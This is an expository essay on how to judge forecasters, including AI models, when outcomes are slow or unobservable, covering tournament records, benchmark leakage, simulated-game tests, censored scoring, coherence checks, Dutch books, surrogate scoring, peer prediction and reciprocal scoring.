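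The Forecasting Research Institute looked for a link between short-run accuracy and long-run views in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the 172 questions have settled. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not significant. Members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and another that extended the current trend.

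Short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of the risks by 2100, so giving more weight to people with better records would barely change the group's estimates. Because nobody yet knows which estimates are right, the result doesn't show whether accurate short-run forecasters are better at long-run questions. A record of 38 questions also measures accuracy imprecisely, which pulls any correlation towards zero.

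Some short-run questions are more relevant to the long run than others. In another project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. One group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the other gave 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. The answers will be evidence about both the risk and who forecasts well.

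### The record on AI progress

In the 2022 tournament, both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
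| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Faster progress in AI makes all four outcomes more likely, so they aren't independent. If they were, the likelihood ratio would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. If they amount to a single event, the ratio is only between 2 and 4 to 1. Even so, the experts led on AI, which the nearly equal overall scores don't show.

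Forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, whereas they had underestimated it in AI. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. An advisor who responded to the AI errors by predicting faster progress in every technology would have made the hydrogen forecasts less accurate.

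Another surprise came in 2026. Alexander reports that in the summer, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems that year. These are seven famous math problems, each with a million-dollar prize. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, with the company's AI, Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* in the newsletter *Understanding AI*.

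Forecasters who said 5% receive a Brier penalty of 0.90 and a logarithmic penalty of 3.00. One surprise does not refute a 5% forecast, since one in twenty such events should happen. But the proof is still evidence, and it favours someone who said 30% over someone who said 5% by 6 to 1.

Alexander says that top forecasters have underestimated AI every year, and links to a long list of their failures, but adds that some experts see no problem. A list of failures can't show whether forecasters are biased, because even a well-calibrated forecaster who answers hundreds of questions will give low probabilities to many events that then happen. An evaluator needs every forecast about AI, including those on breakthroughs that didn't happen.

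### Testing on past events

Evaluators can avoid waiting by asking a language model about events that happened after its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. They already know the answers, so they can score hundreds of forecasts in a day. They can also repeat the test, whereas *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (2026) points out that with live questions, the world has changed by the next attempt.

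The model may have access to the answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka and colleagues, 2025) describes several kinds of leak. Models may know about events after their official cutoff. A search tool limited to old web pages may return pages that someone has since updated. Even the choice of questions can give away answers. If a test in 2026 includes only settled questions, and one asks whether something will happen by 2040, the answer must be yes.

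A small leak of answers can distort a comparison. If an advisor's Brier score would be 0.20 without leaks, knowing the answers to one question in ten lowers it to 0.18. That improvement is larger than the superforecasters' lead over the market price on ForecastBench. Leaks also favour whichever advisor has the later cutoff.

In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev developed a test of how sensitive a model's economic forecasts are to changes in the prompt, such as a false date. None of the models they examined passed.

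Even a test without leaks would provide little evidence about the accuracy of long-range forecasts. If a model's training cutoff was a year ago, evaluators can test it only on forecasts up to a year ahead. To test 25-year forecasts, they would need a model trained on nothing from the past 25 years.

### Forecasting simulated worlds

In a computer game, evaluators can check forecasts of the distant future without waiting, and no model has already read about the outcomes. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a free strategy game in which civilisations expand, trade and fight. The computer plays to turn 60, then a language model gets a report on the state of the game and forecasts what will happen 30 to 210 turns later.

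Across nine models, the average Brier score on yes/no questions rose from 0.205 at 30 turns to 0.264 at 210. Error grew much faster when the models forecast quantities, such as how much money a civilisation would have. Their continuous ranked probability score, which adds up Brier scores over every cut-off, was almost five times as high at 210 turns as at 30.

The ranking of models changed too. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, compared 28 models' accuracy on such quantities with an index of their general capability. At 30 turns, more capable models forecast better, with a rank correlation of 0.67. At 210 turns they forecast worse, with a correlation of −0.42. When two measures have correlations of *a* and *b* with a third, their correlation with each other can be at most

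*ab* + √[(1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)],

which is 0.39 here. By the earlier formula, a model that was ahead of another at 30 turns would still be ahead at 210 turns no more than about 63% of the time. The limit is itself uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the second correlation runs from −0.72 to −0.02, and at −0.02 the limit would be 0.73.

Merrill and colleagues traced the problem to growth that accelerates and then ends abruptly. The more capable models detected the growth and extrapolated it further, so the top of their forecast range was far too high when a war or collapse ended the growth. The more capable models also did worse on a simulated epidemic. They did better when the growth was steady instead of accelerating, even though the series ended in the same kind of crash.

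Real data showed the same pattern. For measles in US states from 1928 to 1962, the correlation between models' capability and their accuracy was 0.64 for forecasts two weeks ahead and −0.41 for forecasts twenty weeks ahead. Forecasts of influenza, which grows less explosively, showed no reversal. The measles forecasts were a severe test because the models saw only unlabelled numbers and had little room to reason. When Merrill and colleagues told 23 of the models that the numbers described a communicable disease, the twenty-week correlation went from −0.50 to −0.08. Similar hints did not help with forecasts of hyperinflation.

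The reversal did not show up on yes/no questions. On those in Freeciv, the more capable models scored better, with a correlation of 0.45. A company that wants to know how high a price could go should therefore not choose an advisor by Brier scores on whether the price will pass a single cut-off.

### Conditional and causal questions

Companies often want to know what will happen if they do something, and the answer can mean two different things. Suppose 20 of 100 suppliers are weak and 80 are strong. Without an emergency loan, 40% of the weak suppliers and 5% of the strong ones fail, and a loan halves the risk for both groups. A bank lends to 15 of the weak suppliers, and 3 of those 15 fail. Of the 85 suppliers without loans, 6 fail.

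| | With a loan | Without a loan |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate among suppliers that did or did not get one | 20% | 7% |
| Failure rate if every supplier did or did not get one | 6% | 12% |

The first row gives the conditional probability that a supplier fails, given that it gets a loan, and the second gives the causal effect of a loan. Suppliers with loans fail more often because the bank lends to weak ones, so a company that mistook the first for the second would conclude that loans are harmful.

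A conditional question settles only if the condition comes true. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) adds that the forecast can determine which conditions come true. If an advisor says a loan would be wasted and the bank therefore refuses it, nobody will find out whether the advisor was right.

According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Alexander heard this from people at the institute and gives no figures. They thought current systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, and they expect better measurements within months.

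Alexander also describes a way to get from conditional forecasts to causal ones. The advisor makes a separate forecast for every combination of relevant circumstances, such as weak suppliers that get loans and weak suppliers that don't. Ten yes/no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person to forecast but takes an AI system little compute. At least one company does something similar, but Alexander knows of no study of how well it works.

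In Freeciv, evaluators can settle causal questions by changing one thing in a saved game and running both versions. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, did this with eleven language models, using changes such as adding money to a treasury or altering one civilisation's attitude to another. They scored the predicted effects with

1 − (total error in the predicted effects) / (total size of the real effects).

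Perfect forecasts would score 1, and always predicting no effect would score 0. Chance also affects how each game continues, so the best achievable score was about 0.39. All eleven models scored below 0, and nine scored below −0.3. The best, Claude Opus 5, scored −0.08. Most models predicted the direction of the effects better than chance but were badly wrong about the size. They changed their forecasts about as much after trivial edits as after real ones.

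In the published scores, models that forecast ordinary quantities more accurately also tended to score better on the size of effects, with a rank correlation of 0.75. The correlation was 0.27 for the direction of effects and −0.05 for inferring civilisations' hidden traits. With eleven models, only the first correlation is clearly different from zero. A good record on ordinary questions may therefore help a company choose the better of two advisors on the size of an effect, even when both would do worse than a forecast of no effect.

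Games are simpler than the real world, and Freeciv's computer players follow fixed rules. But Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between the models' overall scores in the game and their scores in real forecasting contests, so the results are probably relevant outside the game.

### Scoring a forecast before its deadline

Some slow questions provide evidence early. Suppose that at the start of 2027 a company asks two advisors when a rival will launch a cheaper version of its product.

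| Chance of a launch by the end of | First advisor | Second advisor |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 5% |
| 2028 | 40% | 10% |
| 2029 | 55% | 20% |
| 2036 | 90% | 80% |

At the end of 2028, the company knows either when the launch happened or that it hasn't happened yet. Statisticians call the second outcome right-censored. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* recommends scoring only the part of each forecast up to a fixed date. The company can treat each year as a yes/no question about whether the launch has happened by then and add up the Brier penalties, which gives a proper score because each penalty is proper.

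*Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) also gives a logarithmic version. If the launch has happened, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the advisor gave to that date, or here to that year. If not, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the advisor gave to a later launch.

| By the end of 2028 | First advisor, Brier total | Second advisor, Brier total | First advisor, logarithmic | Second advisor, logarithmic |
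|---|---|---|---|---|
| No launch yet | 0.200 | 0.013 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| Launch in 2028 | 0.400 | 0.813 | 1.61 | 3.00 |

The company must include the questions on which nothing has happened. Suppose it asks whether each of 100 events will happen by the end of 2036, and each has a 5% chance of happening in any year until it does. The correct forecast for each is 40%. After two years, about ten events have happened, and only those questions have settled, because none can settle as "no" before the deadline. On those ten, an advisor who always said 90% has a Brier score of 0.01, and one who always said 40% has 0.36. By the end of 2036, when about 40 events have happened, their scores on all 100 questions will be 0.49 and 0.24.

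The company also should not fill in missing dates using the advisors' own forecasts. Jonkers and colleagues found that scores that rely on the forecast this way can rank a worse forecaster above one who states the true probabilities.

The company should also ask for a median date or yearly probabilities instead of an expected date. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* proves that no scoring method of this kind works for an expected date, because that date is an average that depends on what happens after the cut-off. A median date, by which the event is as likely as not to have happened, can be scored.

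Partial scoring tests only the part of a forecast that covers dates already past. Suppose a third advisor agrees with the second up to the end of 2028 but gives a 12% chance that the rival's product will launch by the end of 2036, while the second gives 80%. If there is no launch by the end of 2028, the two will have identical scores at that point despite their disagreement about 2036.

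## What can inconsistency reveal when there are no outcomes?

Suppose an advisor gives a 30% chance that a rival will launch a cheaper product by the end of 2030, and a 20% chance that it will do so by the end of 2036. A launch by 2030 is also a launch by 2036, so the company can already tell that at least one of these forecasts is wrong. The forecasts are incoherent, meaning that together they break the laws of probability.

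The simplest case is an advisor who gives a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and, when asked separately, a 60% chance of no rain. Exactly one of these events will happen, so the advisor's Brier penalties will add up to 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whatever the weather. Answering 50% to both questions would give a total of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 either way, so we already know the advisor will score worse than someone who gives those answers.

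The advisor would also lose money by betting. The advisor would pay 60 for a ticket worth 100 if it rains and another 60 for a ticket worth 100 if it doesn't. The two tickets cost 120 and pay back 100 whatever the weather. Philosophers call a set of bets with a guaranteed loss a Dutch book. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2014), in *Dominating countably many forecasts*, credit the statistician Bruno de Finetti with proving that a finite set of forecasts allows a Dutch book if and only if some other set is certain to beat it on the Brier score.

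The fault would hurt only some users. If the tickets cost 55 each, someone who follows the 60/60 forecasts buys both and loses 10, while someone who follows 50/50 buys neither. At prices below 50 or above 60, both sets of forecasts lead to the same purchases. The Brier difference of 0.02 therefore comes entirely from users with decision thresholds between 50% and 60%.

### The domination theorem

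Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved that this result extends beyond the Brier score to every strictly proper rule that is continuous, meaning that the penalty never jumps when the forecast changes slightly. For every incoherent set of forecasts on a finite list of events, some coherent set has a lower total penalty whatever happens. No coherent set has a higher total than another set under every possible outcome.

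A supplier that fails by the end of 2027 has also failed by the end of 2028, so the second event must be at least as probable as the first. If one forecaster assigns them probabilities of 60% and 90%, and another assigns 95% and 55%, the second forecaster's probabilities are incoherent.

| What happens | Total penalty for 60% and 90% | Total penalty for 95% and 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Fails by the end of 2027 | 0.170 | 0.205 |
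| Fails in 2028 | 0.370 | 1.105 |
| Does neither | 1.170 | 1.205 |

The proof is geometric. In the weather example, the chance of rain goes on one axis and the chance of no rain on the other. The two possible outcomes are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent forecasts form the straight line between them. The total Brier penalty is the squared distance from the forecast to the outcome. The forecast (0.6, 0.6) lies off the line, and the nearest point on the line is (0.5, 0.5). By Pythagoras' theorem, moving there reduces the squared distance to both outcomes by 0.02, the squared length of the move. With more events, the coherent forecasts fill a solid shape whose corners are the possible outcomes, and moving an incoherent forecast to the nearest point of the shape brings it closer to every corner. Predd and colleagues extend the argument to other rules by replacing squared distance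 with a different measure of separation for each rule.

Later work has relaxed the theorem's conditions. Richard Pettigrew announced that it also holds for continuous rules that score the whole set of forecasts at once instead of adding up separate penalties. His proof had flaws, but Michael Nielsen and Alexander Pruss each found a correct one. *Proper Scoring Rules and Domination* (Pruss, 2021) gives a short version. The theorem doesn't require continuity, and *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (Pruss, 2021) identifies the weakest sufficient condition. Some condition is necessary, because Pruss also constructs a strictly proper rule that jumps at 50% and can leave an incoherent forecast unbeaten. The Brier, logarithmic and spherical scores are all continuous, so the theorem applies to them.

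### What coherence does not guarantee

The theorem guarantees that some coherent forecast beats an incoherent one, but most coherent forecasts may not beat it. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain and a 90% chance of no rain is coherent, but has a total penalty of 1.62 if it rains.

| Chance of rain, chance of no rain | Total penalty if it rains | Total penalty if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
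| 60%, 60% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 50%, 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10%, 90% | 1.62 | 0.02 |

If the true chance of rain is above about 31%, the coherent 10/90 forecaster has a worse expected score than the incoherent one.

The guarantee also applies only to the total penalty. If it rains, changing 60/60 to 50/50 raises the penalty on the rain question from 0.16 to 0.25 but lowers the penalty on the other question by more. A company that cares about only one of the questions has no guarantee that making the forecasts coherent will help.

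When both advisors are coherent, the theorem can't show that either is better, because its second half implies that neither can beat the other in every possible outcome. (This differs from dominance between two actual forecasters, which compares their scores on one record under every scoring rule.) An advisor who gives an 80% chance of a launch by 2036 and one who gives 12% may both be coherent, and they could disagree just as much about everything else.

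A check for coherence would also find no fault in the records of A and B if the 100 events have no logical connection, because any 100 probabilities for such events are coherent. The evaluator would have to ask more questions to find a fault. B gave a 0.01% chance to each of 86 events, so by B's own forecasts the chance that at least one of them happens can't be more than 0.86%. If the evaluator asked B for that chance and B answered 20%, the evaluator would know that B had made a mistake, without waiting for the three surprises. But the evaluator would not know whether the mistake was in the 20% or in the 0.01% forecasts.

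### Checks on language models

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) turned this idea into a test for AI systems whose answers nobody can verify. They put 380 forecasting questions, in 1,220 variants, to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The table shows how often each model's answers were strongly inconsistent, with a violation above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

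| Requirement | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question does not change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Totals and records move only one way over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The third check uses questions such as how many people will have climbed Mount Everest by a given year, a number that can't fall. Randomness in the models' answers explained less than a fifth of the strong violations on reworded questions.

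Fluri and colleagues also tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any human. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns doesn't change who is winning, but in 20% of 200,000 such positions it changed the program's evaluation by more than 0.05 on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). A system can therefore be inconsistent and still outperform every human.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, put violations of different rules on one scale by asking how much a trader could be sure of winning from the forecaster. In their imaginary market, a trader's profit equals the amount by which the trader's logarithmic score beats the forecaster's. If the forecaster gives *a* to an event and *b* to its opposite, the largest guaranteed profit is

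−2 ln(√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*)).

For the 60/60 forecasts, the profit is 0.041, which is exactly how much better 50/50 does on the logarithmic score. Paleka and colleagues count a profit of 0.01 or more as a failed check, and forecasts of 50% and 60% would give about that much.

Two proper scoring rules can rank the same advisors differently on coherence, just as they can on accuracy. Suppose one advisor gives an event a 50% chance and its opposite 65%, while another gives them 89% and 1%. The first advisor is more inconsistent when measured by the guaranteed improvement in the Brier score (0.011 against 0.005), but the second is more inconsistent when measured by the guaranteed improvement in the logarithmic score (0.057 against 0.023).

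Paleka and colleagues tested whether consistency predicts accuracy in forecasters built on eight language models, using questions from forecasting sites and questions generated from news articles. A positive correlation in the table means forecasters with larger consistency violations tended to have worse Brier scores.

| Requirement | Forecasting sites | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| P and not-P add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
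| Rewording P changes nothing | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| If P implies Q, P is no likelier than Q | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| "P and Q" is within the limits set by P and Q | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| "P or Q" is within the limits set by P and Q | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| P plus Q equals "P or Q" plus "P and Q" | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| "P or Q" equals P plus "Q but not P" | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| P times "Q given P" equals "P and Q" | 0.92 | 0.71 |
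| The same with a third event | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| P equals its average over Q and not-Q | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The two checks that multiply conditional probabilities did best on both sets of questions. However, few forecasters took part, and some of the ten checks would look good by luck. If the combined correlations hold in general and the measures follow a joint bell curve, a company that picked the more consistent of two random forecasters would get the more accurate one about 66% to 71% of the time. It would probably do worse with two leading advisors, since part of the correlation, Paleka and colleagues think, arises because stronger models are both more accurate and more consistent. Error rates on MMLU, a test of exam questions, correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 and 0.38, only slightly less than consistency did.

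### Newer models and distant questions

The link between consistency and accuracy also appears in models from 2026. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and versions of GPT-5.6. They divided the next day's return on a stock into four ranges and asked, in separate sessions, for the probability of each of the 14 events that those ranges can form. They then computed the best Dutch book against all 14 answers together, which would detect any inconsistency among them.

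Their measure is the guaranteed profit per unit staked, which also equals the smallest error that at least one of the forecasts must contain. If an advisor gives a 60% chance of rain and a 60% chance of no rain, the measure is 0.1, because at least one forecast is off by 10 percentage points or more whatever the true chance of rain. An evaluator can therefore put a lower limit on an advisor's worst error without any outcomes, but not an upper limit.

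The average ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. In a typical set of answers from the Mistral model, at least one probability was wrong by about 20 percentage points. The Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the two rankings had a correlation of 0.91. This is strong evidence that coherence and accuracy are linked on this task, though the task may make such a link more likely. Daily stock returns are very hard to predict, so the models had little chance to show better resolution. A forecaster who sticks to sensible base rates will therefore be both coherent and fairly accurate. Some models' training data may also have included the outcomes, which would affect their Brier scores.

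Irrelevant remarks made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent. Its coherence violations increased when the user mentioned a phone battery at 70%, and increased much more when the user guessed 70% but admitted to knowing little about forecasting. Violations were also three to four times as large for daily returns two, five or ten years away as for the next day's. Nobody can score those distant forecasts yet, so the result doesn't show whether the more coherent of two models is more accurate at that range. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 checks built from questions that settle by 2028, which will allow a test over a few years.

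### Does training for consistency improve accuracy?

An advisor can pass many consistency checks without knowing anything. Paleka and colleagues point out that someone who answers 50% to everything passes three of their ten checks. Andrews and Sarkar note that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. If developers trained advisors to pass the checks, the correlation between passing them and being accurate could disappear.

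Early attempts to improve consistency had narrow effects. When Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to consider the opposite question before answering, the rate of strong violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9% on opposite questions but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on reworded ones. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that generates and answers related questions, then adjusts its answers to remove the trader's profit. This made it more consistent on the checks it used, but did not reliably improve its consistency on other checks or its accuracy.

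*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative experiment. GPT-5.1, with web search, answered 1,587 ForecastBench questions and several logically related questions for each. A smaller model then read GPT-5.1's forecasts and reasoning and produced revised forecasts. Its training rewarded a good Brier score, consistency, and staying close to the original forecasts. The table compares this method with alternatives, and negative numbers are improvements on GPT-5.1's original forecasts.

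| Method | Brier score | Sums that should be 100% | Probabilities in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| No reward for consistency | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| No related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| No access to the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
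| GPT-5.1 told to make forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

Removing the reward for consistency made the forecasts much less consistent, but the small difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance (p = 0.70). The version that used ten separate attempts at the same question instead of related questions was also about as accurate as the full method. Most of the gain in accuracy seems to have come from learning to weigh the reasoning. The last row shows that an advisor can become perfectly consistent but less accurate.

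Training for accuracy doesn't reliably produce consistency either. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a small model trained to forecast with reinforcement learning. Its violations on Paleka and colleagues' checks fell by 15% overall, but violations on the check comparing a question with its opposite rose by 46%. Better calibration may not help, since Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, found that common ways of improving calibration left logical violations unchanged.

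In *Revealed Rationality*, economist Isaiah Andrews (2026) proposes using the size of the best Dutch book as a training penalty, which developers can calculate without outcomes. He proposes it only alongside other training signals, because a coherent model's beliefs could still be terrible. A company that uses consistency to compare advisors should ask the related questions in separate sessions. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions to GPT-OSS-120B at once, its incoherence almost vanished, so that test would have shown the company only that the model could make its answers add up.

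## Can forecasters be scored against each other instead of against outcomes?

When two advisors are both coherent but disagree, a company that can't wait for the outcome could compare each advisor's answers with those of other forecasters. This works if the other forecasters' answers are related to the truth and their mistakes are unrelated to the advisors' mistakes.

### A noisy stand-in for the outcome

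Suppose a company wants to know which suppliers would have failed without the emergency loan they received. Nobody can observe this, but an accountant can study each supplier's books and answer yes or no. From similar suppliers that got no loan, the company knows that the accountant misses 20% of failures and wrongly predicts failure for 20% of survivors.

Treating the accountant's answers as the truth would reward the wrong forecasts. A forecaster who gives a supplier a 90% chance of failing expects the accountant to say yes with a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%, so stating 74% has the best expected Brier score. Liu, Wang and Chen (2020), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, correct for this. Let *e*₁ be the chance that the stand-in is "no" when the event happens, and *e*₀ the chance that it is "yes" when the event does not. Let *S*₁ and *S*₀ be the forecaster's ordinary penalties if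 the event does and does not happen. The corrected penalty is

[(1 − *e*₀)*S*₁ − *e*₁*S*₀] / (1 − *e*₁ − *e*₀) if the stand-in is "yes", and

[(1 − *e*₁)*S*₀ − *e*₀*S*₁] / (1 − *e*₁ − *e*₀) if it is "no".

The table applies this to a 90% forecast with error rates of 20%.

| | Stand-in is "yes" | Stand-in is "no" | Average if the event happens | Average if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Brier score | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.17 | 0.65 |
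| Corrected Brier score | −0.257 | 1.077 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

The corrected averages equal the penalties that the true outcome would have produced. The correction works for any proper rule, so it preserves disagreements between rules, like the one over A and B.

The corrected scores are noisier. If the events have a 50% chance of happening and the stand-in has error rates of 20%, the standard deviation of the difference between two forecasters' scores is 1.67 times as large, so detecting a gap of 0.01 takes 4,900 questions instead of 1,764. With error rates of 40% it takes 44,100, and with 50% the stand-in contains no information about the outcomes.

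A stand-in that is itself a probability needs no correction if it is right on average. If the true probability is *p*, the forecast is *q* and the stand-in is *x*, the expected value of (*q* − *x*)² is (*q* − *p*)² plus the variance of *x*. That variance is the same for every forecaster, so it doesn't change the ranking. Witkowski and colleagues developed this method, called proxy scoring, in 2017 and suggested using a group's average forecast, moved further from 50%, as the stand-in.

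### Estimating the error rates without outcomes

Usually nobody knows the stand-in's error rates. Liu and colleagues estimate them from how often forecasters agree. For each question, they pick another forecaster at random and draw a "yes" with the probability that forecaster stated. They then count how often one, two and three such answers to the same question are all "yes". If *b* is the base rate of the events, these frequencies should be

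*b*(1 − *e*₁) + (1 − *b*)*e*₀,

*b*(1 − *e*₁)² + (1 − *b*)*e*₀², and

*b*(1 − *e*₁)³ + (1 − *b*)*e*₀³.

Suppose the frequencies are 38%, 22% and 15.9%. One solution is a base rate of 30% with error rates of 20%. Another is a base rate of 70% with error rates of 80%, which would mean that the forecasters are usually wrong. To choose between them, the evaluator has to know whether the events happen more or less than half the time.

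The method requires that there be many similar questions and that the forecasters' errors be independent given the outcome. Liu and colleagues tested it on 14 sets of human judgments with known answers. The corrected Brier scores, calculated without those answers, correlated above 0.8 with the Brier scores calculated from them in nine sets. Proxy scoring reached that level in at most six.

This is good evidence that the method can separate careful forecasters from careless ones. It is weaker evidence that the method can separate two leading advisors, who differ much less than the members of a crowd. Half of the sets came from forecasting tournaments in which the majority was right on 86% to 96% of questions, so the other forecasters were an unusually good substitute for the outcomes. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a project that used surrogate scores for forecasts about scientific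 claims, including questions that would never be resolved. The project gave more weight to forecasters with better scores, but its organisers cautioned that without the answers they could not say much about whether those forecasters were the real experts.

### Answers that are more common than expected

Someone who expects to be in the minority may be tempted to conform if an evaluator rewards agreement. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, removes this temptation by rewarding answers that are more common than people predicted. Each respondent chooses an answer and predicts what share of the others will choose each one. For a respondent who gives answer *k*, the score is

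ln(*x*ₖ / *g*ₖ) + Σⱼ *x*ⱼ ln(*y*ⱼ / *x*ⱼ),

where *x*ⱼ is the share of respondents who chose answer *j*, *y*ⱼ is this respondent's prediction of that share, and *g*ⱼ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. Unlike a penalty, a higher score is better. The first term rewards a surprisingly common answer and the second rewards an accurate prediction. An organiser can also multiply the second term by any positive weight.

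Suppose 30% of a large group of experts say that a supplier would have failed without its loan. Those experts predict that 40% of the group will say so, while the other experts predict 10%.

| Answer | Share of experts | First term | Second term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 30% | 0.68 | −0.02 | 0.66 |
| No | 70% | −0.13 | −0.15 | −0.28 |

The geometric mean of the predictions for "yes" is 15%, so "yes" was twice as common as the group predicted, and the minority who answered "yes" score better.

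Honest answers tend to score better because people's own opinions are evidence about what others think. Someone who has seen signs of trouble at the supplier has reason to think others saw them too, and so expects "yes" to be more common than the group predicts. The proof assumes a large group of respondents who start with the same beliefs and update them by Bayes' theorem.

But the experts who said yes would get the same score if they had all read the same false rumour. An incentive to report beliefs honestly is useful when respondents might lie, but it doesn't guarantee that better-informed respondents score higher.

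### Answers that help to predict other answers

Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, rewards an answer for the information it gives about someone else's answer. Suppose 10% of suppliers will fail, and two inspectors each form an impression that is right 80% of the time, independently of the other's. An inspector with a bad impression of a supplier should expect only a 38% chance that the other shares it. If the company paid the inspectors for giving the same answer, this inspector would do better to say "safe".

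Under peer prediction, the company turns each inspector's answer into a forecast of the other inspector's answer. "Will fail" becomes a 38% forecast that the other inspector will say "will fail", and "safe" becomes a 22% forecast of that same answer. The company then scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule. An inspector with a bad impression expects a Brier score of 0.237 from reporting it and 0.265 from hiding it.

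This holds only if the other inspector is honest. If the other always says "safe", the best reply is to always say "safe" too. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, cite an experiment in which participants settled into such dishonest patterns more often than into honest reporting. They also object that a peer prediction score measures how strongly a report correlates with other reports, not how accurate it is. They designed surrogate scoring to measure accuracy.

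### Predicting what skilled forecasters will say

In reciprocal scoring, forecasters predict the median forecast of a separate group with a good record. Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested this in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), using questions whose answers would be known within four weeks. They asked 1,284 people about ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, and randomly varied what they had to do to win a $100 prize. A panel of 17 superforecasters answered the same questions.

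The table gives each group's median error, measured in standard deviations from the average of the group whose prizes depended on luck. A more negative number is better.

| Prize for | Error of the middle forecast | Error over five percentiles | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Closeness to the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Luck | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
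| Accuracy (superforecasters) | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

On the middle forecast, people who tried to match the panel did about as well as those who tried to match reality (*p* = 0.40). They did slightly worse over all five percentiles (*p* = 0.03), but both groups clearly beat the people whose prizes depended on luck. Reciprocal scoring can therefore motivate people to forecast carefully. The experiment compared groups, so it doesn't show whether the individuals with the best reciprocal scores were also the most accurate. The superforecasters on the panel were also competing for accuracy prizes, an incentive that no panel has on a question that never settles.

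In a second study, in August 2020, two teams of skilled forecasters estimated US deaths from COVID-19 with and without 13 policies, such as a mask mandate. Each forecaster earned more for being closer to the other team's median. The teams did not communicate, but their rankings of the policies had a correlation of 0.83. Some of these rankings fit later research, including the low value they gave to banning gatherings of more than 50 people. There was weaker support for ranking a strict three-week stay-at-home order as the top single policy.

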